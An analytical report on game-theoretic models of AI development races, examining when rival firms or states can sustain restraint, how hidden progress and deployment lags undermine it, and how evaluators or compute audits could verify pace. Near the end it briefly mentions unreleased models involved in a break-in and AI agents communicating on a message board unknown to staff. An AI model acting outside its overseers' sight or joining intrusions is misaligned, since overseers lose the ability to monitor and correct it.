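Subversion occurs because the countries have different things to lose. By racing, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still has a 62% chance if it pauses, and prefers that to a higher chance of winning with an AI that might destroy it, so it pauses. This keeps the chance of catastrophe under 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. A forecaster would still be wrong to assume that the leader's pause would stop the laggard too.

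The thresholds are very sensitive to the inputs. For equal rivals, reducing W to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a mutual pause from 1.6 to about 0.8, and the one for pausing alone from 8.9 to about 5.9. Doubling σ lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then has less effect on who wins. Doubling the risk of racing to 30% lowers the threshold for a mutual pause to about 0.6 but raises the one for pausing alone to about 21, because in the model a country that takes twice the risk gains twice the boost in speed.

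Two features of the equations limit how generally they apply. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one country always wins, so σ actually represents luck. And when both countries pause, one of them still builds a safe superintelligence, so "pausing" means developing carefully, and a country gives up little by doing it. The LessWrong post assumes that a mutual pause produces nothing. With a 15% risk, a mutual pause is stable under its formula only if doom is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times in Roussel and colleagues' model. People who disagree about whether a pause could hold may therefore be disagreeing about what would follow it.

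### Does the first to arrive really win?

The weakest of the four premises may be that being first brings such a large advantage. Advocates of racing often assume that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. If AI improves continuously, a country might need a lead of 15 levels of capability rather than one. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build.

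A large lead would be hard to keep. Catching up is often easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a developer that is behind can train its model on the outputs of a better one. AI companies currently cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model. A country that expected a rival to dominate it might also sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres.

The strongest reply is that recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one. Once AI makes research ten times as fast, a three-month lead amounts to ten times as much progress in capability. The leader could then extend its lead before anyone else had time to steal its model or build weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid development would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a government could not dominate others with an AI it did not control.

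That answer reduces the expected value of winning only for developers who believe the risk is real. A developer confident in its own safety work will see a fast takeoff mainly as a reason to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that their points are inconclusive and that AI might improve companies' security enough to prevent theft.

Their payoff tables start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because a race is so dangerous, and racing alone to 3 because winning may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers racing is never worse than restraint, and it is still better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. Restraint would require either a slightly lower value for racing alone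 or something outside the table, such as an enforceable agreement, that makes the rival's restraint more certain.

Restraint can also erode when the winner wouldn't dominate the world. In the simple game, erosion depends only on whether g is greater than p × c, and an ordinary commercial lead can be enough if a company thinks the danger is small or distrusts its rivals.

Gan's model suggests that labs could go through takeoff much faster when a head start is worth more. Three labs compete for commercial leadership, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. They get through takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months if they all followed the common rule that best served their joint interest. If a head start mattered half as much, takeoff would last about 29 months, and if it didn't matter at all, 55 months. Gan chose the effect of a head start so that the simulated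 labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, so these figures are not evidence that real competition is this strong.

If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the labs in Gan's model would slow down to the pace set by the common rule. Theft and copying should have a similar but weaker effect, since they shorten how long a leader benefits from its speed. If rivals took some months to catch up, labs would regain part of their reason to race.

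### What a single choice leaves out

Most of these models have each side choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Real developers watch their rivals and respond. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had 338 people play a version of Han's race in pairs. Each round, participants chose safe or unsafe development after seeing their opponent's previous choice and position. Unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast but raised a player's own risk of losing everything after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

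Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafe, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict it either. The best predictor was the opponent's last move. When the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant would play unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their planned tests failed, and a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. But the results suggest that a developer's restraint may depend more on what its rivals have just done than on how dangerous it thinks AI is.

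Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a game with a sequence of moves would be more realistic than theirs. They expect a country in such a game to pause until further gains in safety were worth less than getting ahead of its rival. Abraham and colleagues add that repeated choices can make cooperation stable where a single one would not.

In one pattern that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the trailing developer always races. The leader races until its capability exceeds safety by a chosen amount, then pauses until either safety work or its rival catches up. A modeller who allowed each developer only one choice would have to class the leader as either racing or pausing, although it does both.

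## Can rivals who watch each other sustain restraint?

Two companies that care only about profit can hold AI development to a safe pace if each sees at once when the other speeds up and the danger is large compared with the growth they give up. Fudenberg and Koh prove this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They also prove that when the danger is moderate, racing is just as stable as restraint, so the same companies under the same conditions could do either.

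### A game between two profit-seekers

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The safety threshold rises at speed g whatever the firms do. Both firms face a hazard whenever the more capable one is above the threshold by some distance, D.

A firm's profit at any moment is

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α (alpha) measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β (beta) how much its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if both advance by the same amount. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms consider no other harm from it. Any restraint therefore comes from the fear of losing future profits, not from regulation or moral concern.

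Fudenberg and Koh mostly study Markov perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each firm's speed depends only on where the two firms and the safety threshold currently stand, and neither firm could gain by changing its strategy from any position. They compare two pairs of strategies. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm's speed depends on its position:

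| Position | Speed in the pacing profile |
|---|---|
| Behind the rival | 1 |
| Level with the rival, below the threshold | 1 |
| Level, on the threshold | g |
| Level, a little above the threshold | 0 until safety catches up |
| Level, far above the threshold | 1 |
| Ahead of the rival | Whatever pays best while the rival races to catch up |

As D grows, developers' speed falls to zero just above the threshold and then jumps back to its maximum. A modeller who assumed that developers keep slowing down as D grows would therefore get the wrong speeds at the far end of this table.

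### Why there are two cutoffs

The reasoning is easiest to follow when the hazard is a constant, λ (lambda), everywhere above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace at speed g, profits grow at only g(α − β). Pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) in growth and saves it from a hazard of λ, so both firms are better off pacing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

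Below this cutoff, no Markov perfect equilibrium has the firms pacing along the threshold forever. A firm that starts racing earns at least as much as it would if both raced, because its rival cannot go faster than full speed and the danger is the same either way. So if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, each firm will race.

The second cutoff comes from a leader on the threshold whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows from full speed to g, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, and its rival does nothing in return. But the leader sets the frontier, so by slowing down it removes the danger until the rival catches up. That is worth doing if

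λ > (1 − g)α

Above this cutoff, racing forever is no longer a firm's best reply to a rival that races forever, so it is not an equilibrium for both to do so. The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, which is what a firm gains when its rival slows down too.

Theorem 1 in the paper combines these results. Of the two profiles, only racing is an equilibrium below the lower cutoff, both are equilibria between the cutoffs, and only permanent pacing is an equilibrium above the upper cutoff. When the hazard rises with distance, the theorem uses the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a race starting from the threshold the same value.

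### The same firms at three levels of danger

If α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If one unit of time is ten years, profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and by 5% when both pace, and firms discount the future at 30% a year. The cutoffs are then hazards of 5% and 10% a year.

From a level start on the threshold, pacing forever is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.40

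or four years of current profit. Racing forever is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (2 + λ)

The table also applies the same formulas to firms that make different choices and stick to them.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race while rival paces | Pace while rival races | Profiles that are equilibria | Chance of disaster in ten years if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (3% a year) | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 | Racing | 26% |
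| 0.9 (9% a year) | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.256 | Racing and pacing | 59% |
| 1.2 (12% a year) | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 | Pacing | 70% |

At a hazard of 0.3, the firms race, and each is better off doing so even though disaster is certain eventually, because profits a few decades away count for almost nothing at this discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh can rule out every other outcome, including partial restraint based on the history of play, only if r + λ exceeds (α² + β²) / (α − β). In this example that threshold is 5 and r + λ is 3.3, so partial restraint remains possible.

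At 0.9, firms that each made a single binding choice would face a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing becomes an equilibrium once firms can respond to each other, because a firm that stops pacing cannot expect its rival to continue.

But racing is an equilibrium at 0.9 too, and a firm cannot end a race just by slowing down first. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader on the threshold and a follower 0.1 units behind, a gap that takes two years to close on the ten-year scale. The leader gets 0.345 if it races from the start. If it slows to the safe pace instead, it gets 0.370 if its rival catches up and then slows down too, but 0.340 if its rival catches up and keeps racing, because it has then given up its lead for only two safe years. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

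At 1.2, the leader would get 0.322 by slowing until its rival caught up and then racing, compared with 0.313 by racing from the start, so it slows down even if it expects nothing in return. This holds only when one firm is ahead. If two firms are exactly level and one slows down alone, the other becomes the frontier and the danger is the same as before.

In the middle region, where there are two equilibria, exact figures for capability, safety and profits do not determine how fast developers go. The modeller also has to specify what developers expect of each other, perhaps by drawing the racing or the pacing outcome at random in each run. Events that change these expectations but not the technology, such as a joint announcement or a broken promise, could therefore change the length of takeoff.

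Some of what executives say fits the middle region. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A firm that planned to race regardless could easily have made the same statements.

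### Racing first, pausing later, or never pausing

A leader above the threshold sometimes does best by continuing to race before it pauses. Its lead holds while both firms go at full speed and starts to shrink once it pauses. If the hazard rises gradually with distance above the threshold, racing slightly longer adds little danger, so the leader delays the pause until the added danger outweighs the value of the lead.

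Fudenberg and Koh describe a case where the safety threshold rises at 0.9 and the hazard is 4.8 × D. The leader starts slightly above the threshold, races further, and then stops. Its rival draws level before safety catches up. Both wait for the threshold to reach them, then pace together. An observer who saw only the first part would conclude that the leader did not intend to slow down.

If the hazard is constant, the full danger begins as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold, so the leader has no reason to postpone the pause. It either pauses immediately or races forever.

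Firms far above the threshold don't pause, because they would give up growth during a long wait while the models they had already built remained dangerous. In the worked example, the formulas put the point of no return at D = 0.062 for a hazard of 0.9 and at D = 0.093 for a hazard of 1.2. Two firms racing from the threshold would reach these points in about 15 and 22 months respectively. After that, firms following the pacing profile race forever, even at a hazard where racing from the threshold is not an equilibrium.

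The model's least reassuring result is that when capabilities are far ahead of safety, profit-seeking firms have no reason to wait for safety to catch up, however clearly they see each other. Many people who call for a slowdown believe that AI capabilities have already outrun safety. Self-interested restraint works best for developers who start early, when the danger is still small and least likely to alarm anyone.

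### How the threat of a race supports pacing

In the pacing profile, if one firm breaks away, its rival punishes it by racing to catch up. If the rival draws level while both are close enough to the threshold, the punishment ends and both go back to pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh also analyse a harsher strategy, the grim trigger, in which both firms pace until either departs from the agreed path, after which both race forever. They allow for a wider range of profit functions and assume that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Permanent pacing is then possible if and only if each firm prefers it to joint racing at every point. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a racing rival when the hazard stays within this limit. No equilibrium is worse for the firm that broke away.

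In the worked example, whether the threat of a rival racing matters depends on the hazard. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm would get 0.40 from pacing. It would get 0.417 from breaking away if its rival never reacted, but only 0.345 if the rival raced as soon as it noticed. At 1.2, breaking away would yield only 0.370 even if the rival never reacted, so neither firm needs a threat to stay on the safe path. At 0.3, the threat doesn't deter either firm, because both would rather race.

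A grim trigger seems a poor choice for real companies, because they might mistake a rival's unusually successful training run for a broken promise and then race forever. The pacing profile would let them recover from the mistake, provided they had not already gone too far above the threshold.

Cooperation between firms can also be dangerous. Under some conditions, including a constant hazard between the two cutoffs and r + λ below α, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they go above the threshold and risk disaster to do so. The worked example does not meet these conditions, but the result is a reason not to assume that developers who coordinate will coordinate on safety.

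### Faster safety work and more patient firms

Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the upper one from 1 to 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, where only racing was an equilibrium, pacing becomes one too. At a hazard of 0.9, racing stops being an equilibrium.

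Faster safety work also has an opposite effect, since it keeps the frontier closer to the threshold and so makes a race less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong under their assumptions about the hazard. But when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, safety work that is almost as fast as racing may not rule out a race. With α, β and r as in the example, racing remains an equilibrium at any g below 1 if the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance.

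Gan finds a less favourable response in the model of three competing labs. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their research effort the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, the labs raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Gan's labs each choose a fixed share and cannot respond to one another, so they react to better safety mainly by going faster. Better safety work reduces the danger in both models, but it leads to restraint only where firms can adjust their pace in response to their rivals'.

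Patience has no effect on the cutoffs if the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises with distance, the worst dangers of a race come late, and a more patient firm gives them more weight, so a lower discount rate favours pacing. Executives who expect to leave within a few years, or who need to raise money next quarter, would therefore probably push a company towards racing.

### What changes with more than two firms?

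The AI industry has more than two leading developers, and models in which firms cannot respond to each other suggest that this makes restraint harder. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected payoff for them. In Gan's main set-up, labs devote 11% of their computing power to capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four.

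Being able to see each other stop could offset some of this. In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and the danger comes only from further development. Past a certain point, a firm left racing alone would prefer to stop. Its rival knows this, so the rival can stop first and rely on the firm to follow. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, since each can count on the remaining ones to see it stop and follow in turn.

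That chain depends on every firm being rational and knowing that the others are. *Racing to Ruin* also considers firms that suspect their rival might never stop and that learn of a stop only after a delay. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is intermediate, the firms might stop immediately or race to ruin. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Adding competitors probably makes restraint less likely, even when all the firms can see each other, because it raises the chance that one of them will never stop. That last point is an inference, since the paper analyses trust only between two firms.

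### What if AI speeds up its own development?

Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1, which leaves out recursive self-improvement. How much this omission matters depends on how strong the feedback loop has become. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. In September 2026 they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they saw signs that it was rising. Both numbers are rough. Even a loop too weak to sustain itself could make racing considerably faster than the model allows.

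Self-improvement would likely raise the hazard needed for restraint. If the top speed is m instead of 1, pacing means giving up growth at a rate of m − g instead of 1 − g, and the cutoffs become (m − g)(α − β) and (m − g)α. Doubling the top speed in the worked example raises them from 0.5 and 1 to 1.5 and 3, so the firms would race at a hazard of 1.2, where they previously paced. Self-improvement would also weaken the threat of a race if an early lead grew by itself, because even a rival that responded immediately might never catch up.

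The danger might grow as well. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard rises at most in proportion to distance. If it instead rose steeply as AI approached full automation of research, firms would have more reason to stop, provided they had not already passed the point of no return. The overall effect of self-improvement is therefore uncertain, but it favours racing unless the danger grows at least as fast as the speed.

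A higher top speed can also undermine a pause that has already begun. Gan models two countries that have stopped capability research while their computing power keeps growing. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. After two years, it would need 5.74 months. In Gan's example, which includes the cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. By contrast, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace forever, partly because the time a rival needs to catch up never changes.

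### What if restraint changes the pace of safety work?

In the model, the speed of safety work, g, is the same whether firms race or pause. If a firm that slowed down moved its researchers and chips to safety, g would be higher during restraint. Pacing would then be worth more and racing would be worth the same, so firms would pace at lower levels of danger. If safety researchers need to study ever stronger models, g would be lower during restraint, and firms would pace only at higher levels of danger.

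Firms may also spend too little on safety, even when spending more would help them pace. Both firms share a single threshold, so one that pays to raise it also lets its rival safely go faster. This follows from the structure of Fudenberg and Koh's model, though firms in it cannot choose how much safety work to do.

### What if nobody knows how dangerous a race is?

Unlike real developers, the firms in the model know the hazard and the location of the threshold, and they agree about both. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.3 and the other believes it is 1.2, the first will abandon any joint pace, so whether restraint lasts depends on the less worried firm.

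Shared uncertainty can favour racing too. Suppose both firms think the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2. Racing is worth 0.5 in the first case and 0.313 in the second, an average of 0.406, compared with 0.40 for pacing. If they knew the hazard was 0.6, the average of the two, racing would be worth only 0.385 and they would prefer to pace. Uncertainty raises the value of racing because the profits from a harmless race keep growing, while the firm's loss from a dangerous race is limited because the race ends early. This calculation leaves out learning. Pacing would be worth more if waiting helped firms find out which case they were in.

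### What if disaster costs more than profits?

For a firm that cares only about profits, the danger has to be very high before restraint pays. If pacing cost each firm 30 percentage points of annual profit growth, the hazard rate would have to exceed 0.3 per year, which means about a one-in-four chance of disaster each year. In a fast-growing industry, fear of lost profits alone is therefore unlikely to hold developers back at risk levels that most people would already find alarming.

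Executives also have lives and families to lose, and some care about everyone else's. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge in a footnote that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of society's losses into account. In the constant-hazard case, a firm that regards a disaster as ten times as bad as losing its future profits will behave as if the hazard were ten times as high. In the worked example, pacing would then be possible at a hazard of 0.5% a year instead of 5%. Roussel and colleagues found the same effect in their model of two countries.

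Relaxing this assumption favours restraint more clearly than relaxing any of the other four. It also makes the forecast depend on developers' beliefs and motives, since two companies with the same technology and profits might respond at very different levels of danger.

With any of these changes, rivals still need to see each other's pace. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm's payoff from breaking away approaches 0.417 the longer it can hide that it has sped up, while pacing is worth only 0.40.

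## What happens when rivals cannot see each other's progress?

A company can use a new model for months before outsiders learn that it exists. If it has agreed to hold back, it can break the agreement and build a lead before any rival responds. When the danger is moderate, the threat of a race supports restraint, and hidden progress weakens that threat. How much it does so depends on the deployment lag, the time between when a company has a model and when rivals can observe it.

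### How long a lag can restraint survive?

In an extension of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms deploy each model a fixed time, L, after building it. A model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. Each firm keeps to the safe pace, g, as long as it has always done so and has seen nothing suspicious from its rival. Otherwise it races forever.

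Suppose one firm secretly starts racing. For a period of length L, its deployed models improve at full speed while its rival's improve at g, so its profits grow at a rate of α − βg. Then the rival's response takes effect, both firms race, and profits grow at α − β. The rival cannot go faster than full speed, so the cheating firm keeps a lead of (1 − g)L for good. With a constant hazard λ, cheating is worth

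B(L) = (1 − x) / (r − α + βg + λ) + x / (r − α + β + λ)

where x = e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)L)

This is a weighted average of what the firm would get if its rival never reacted and what it would get if its rival reacted at once. The weight on an immediate reaction, x, falls from 1 towards 0 as the lag gets longer.

In the worked example from the previous section (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5), pacing is worth 0.40. At a hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth

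B(L) = (1 − x) / 2.4 + x / 2.9 = 0.417 − 0.072x

The two are equal when x is 0.232, which means a lag of 0.61, since x = e^(−2.4L). Fudenberg and Koh call this lag L* and state in Proposition 4 that, at intermediate hazards, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than L*. At a hazard of 0.6, B(L) is 0.476 − 0.092x, which equals 0.40 when x is 0.832, so L* is only 0.09.

| Hazard | Cheating if the rival never reacts | Cheating if the rival reacts at once | L* | L* if one unit of time is ten years |
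|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.476 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 0.455 | 0.370 | 0.20 | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 0.435 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 6 years |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.333 | No limit | No limit |

One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. On the ten-year scale used earlier, even the tighter limits seem to allow plenty of time. But if growth, danger and discounting all ran ten times as fast, the limit would be about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and about one month at a hazard of 0.6.

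If the hazard is below 0.5, no lag is short enough to sustain restraint, because both firms would rather race. If it is 1 or higher, restraint can hold at any lag, because a firm gains nothing by cheating even if its rival never reacts. Mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so a lag short enough to make restraint possible doesn't guarantee it. A firm that slows down alone beside an equally advanced rival gives up profits without reducing the danger.

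The model's weakest assumption is that unreleased models are harmless. Firms that pace in this model have internal models beyond the current safety threshold, and rely on safety work to catch up before they deploy them. If those models were dangerous as soon as they existed, a firm that raced in secret for 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 would face a 42% chance of disaster before earning anything extra. By the same formulas, racing in secret would then not be worthwhile at a hazard of 0.9 or 0.6. A company is therefore most tempted to race in secret when it believes its unreleased models are under control.

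### Stopping when nobody can see it

Firms may also be unable to see when a rival stops racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. Until then, the rival keeps improving its technology, which takes profits from the firm that stopped and keeps everyone in danger. If the average delay is too long, no firm gains by stopping alone, and both may race until a disaster occurs. This can happen even when racing forever would not be an equilibrium if firms saw each other stop immediately.

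With short enough delays, both firms eventually stop, but each would like to stop second, because a firm that waits for confirmation that its rival has stopped gets a more advanced technology than one that stops without it. Under one further condition, this waiting advances the technology past the point where the firms would otherwise have stopped, by an average amount at most proportional to the delay.

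A modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop, which can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium. They find this effect only when firms have moderate trust in each other.

### Can it be safer not to know?

*Racing to the Precipice*, the model in which teams give up safety to improve their odds of winning, offers a more general reason to doubt that transparency makes a race safer. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 2 that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a chance of disaster of 0% when the teams know nobody's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both.

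Teams that know nothing take full precautions here, because cutting them would improve their odds of winning too little to justify the risk. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead takes so few precautions that the chance of disaster is 80%, while one that is at least 1 ahead takes every precaution. The danger comes from close races, which teams can recognise when capabilities are public.

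The ranking can change when the teams are less hostile and capability matters less. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run only from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. It is still lowest, at 50%, when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result because the two models differ in what developers learn and whether they can respond. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single, final choice. They never see a rival cut its precautions, and could not respond if they did. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so they can also tell from a rival's capability whether it has kept to the agreed pace, and respond. A real developer is in both positions. It might be frightened into skipping tests by news that a rival is two months behind,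 but it might also hold back from speeding up because it knows the rival would notice.

It is therefore best for companies to share information about their conduct, such as whether they have increased their research effort, and to reveal as little as possible about how far the research has got. The two are hard to separate completely, because rivals can estimate a company's capability from its effort over time.

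An agreement to share the winnings would also make it safer to reveal capabilities. With the pledge from the earlier windfall example, the 42% chance of disaster would fall to 28%. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to withdraw from such a pledge after learning one another's capabilities. Their model assumes that the winner honours the pledge, but it might be hard to enforce against a company that had just become extremely powerful.

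### When luck matters more than a small lead

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states:

chance of winning = e^(m × own performance) / (e^(m × own performance) + e^(m × rival's performance))

Performance is capability minus safety, and m is decisiveness, meaning how much a lead in performance improves a side's chance of winning. When m is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning whatever it does. When m is 6, a side with a lead of 0.1 has a 65% chance. As m grows without limit, the side that is ahead becomes certain to win, however small its lead, as in Armstrong's model.

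Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is never more dangerous for states to know nobody's capability, including their own, than to know only their own. Whether it is safer for them to know their rival's as well depends on decisiveness (m). In the example they plot, with high enmity, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. When luck plays a large part, a small cut in safety gives little advantage, and states that know they are evenly matched quickly restore their precautions as luck becomes more important. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour more slowly. Public information also lets a state see when it is too far behind for cutting corners to help.

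The researchers illustrate the danger of secrecy with the American missile build-up. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then discovered in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 to its own 40. The researchers illustrate the opposite problem with the 1957 launch of the satellite Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close rival that made the United States hurry. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

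During takeoff, the race could become more decisive as AI takes over more research and a small lead becomes easier to extend. Revealing capabilities might then help early on and do harm later, at least among developers who cannot respond to one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress probably also believe the race is decisive, so revealing capabilities might become harmful before the technology has changed much.

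### How far ahead are unreleased models?

By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models much stronger than their public ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who say the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. IT之家's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026), a Chinese summary of Mills's Axios report, says the companies find it hard to establish that the models are safe enough for the public. Employees and researchers were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, and whether to train new ones at all.

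The companies' published results support these accounts. As IT之家 points out, the Claude model behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an unreleased research version, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. Unreleased models were also involved in the Hugging Face break-in, which is direct evidence against the assumption that a model becomes dangerous only when it is deployed.

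A modeller cannot infer the lag in months from a gap in capability. Companies sometimes reveal a model without releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. According to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), the company's August risk report disclosed another internal model that outperformed Mythos 5, then its best public one. The disclosure date matters more than the release date to rivals deciding whether to hold back. A takeoff model should therefore record separately when an AI system starts to help with research, when rivals learn of it and when customers get it.

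Holding back the release of models can make it harder to sustain restraint in developing them. When Anthropic paused general releases in November, rivals lost one way to judge its progress. If companies stopped releasing frontier models altogether, rivals would have to rely on leaks, published results and whatever the companies chose to disclose.

### How reliable does detection have to be?

Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In Gan's model of two countries that have agreed to pause, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each, an undetected breakout is worth 3.2, and a country whose rival catches it in time gets 1.0, because both then race. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, since

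0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5

At the start of the pause, when the response time is 12 months, inspectors who take 31 months on average to find a violation would be good enough. But the response time shrinks as stocks of chips grow, and after two years inspectors would have to find violations in about 15 months on average. In Gan's example, inspections that fast cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. The fastest inspections the countries would pay for take 18 months on average to find a violation.

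Deterrence in this sense leaves a lot of risk. A country that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued victory more than its rival realised, would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than the countries would accept. Gan admits that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, so the percentages are illustrative. The calculation still shows that a monitoring scheme might be adequate against rational, well-understood rivals but not against others.

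### Evaluators with an employee's access

One way to shorten the lag is to let outsiders watch development from inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

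Such evaluators could notice a new training run or a shift of staff to capability research long before a release. Fudenberg and Koh mention them as a way to shorten or even eliminate the lag. Evaluators could also tell rivals that a company had moved faster than it promised without revealing how capable its models were, which would avoid some of the danger in Armstrong's model.

This works only if rivals hear about a violation quickly. If evaluators reported every three months and took another month to agree on what the company could redact, an advance could stay secret for up to four months. Anthropic's redactions to METR's autumn assessment show how such a delay might arise.

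Evaluators could also miss things. A company could hide a project from them, or the staff they question might not know what their own AI systems are doing, as with the message board that OpenAI's agents used. Evaluators at American companies would learn little about a secret government programme abroad or a competitor that refused to admit them.

Anthropic committed to this step in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. METR examined Anthropic's research that autumn, but a single assessment is less than the permanent access Amodei described. Anthropic's commitment would make it harder for the company to race in secret, but a rival without evaluators could still do so, and pacing requires both companies' progress to be visible.

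### An audited account of computing power

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish how they use their chips. A company would log every job it runs, with details such as the user, the type of chip, the hours used and whether the results feed into training. AI and human reviewers would then classify each job by whether it helps to improve capabilities. The company would convert its use of different chips into a common unit and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

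Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure shows a company using 64% of its computing power for capability research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for research that does not improve capabilities. Rivals who saw the share for capability research change would learn about the company's effort without seeing its models. Larsen and Dean also want companies to reduce that share, which they expect would delay an intelligence explosion, but the disclosures could support almost any kind of pacing agreement.

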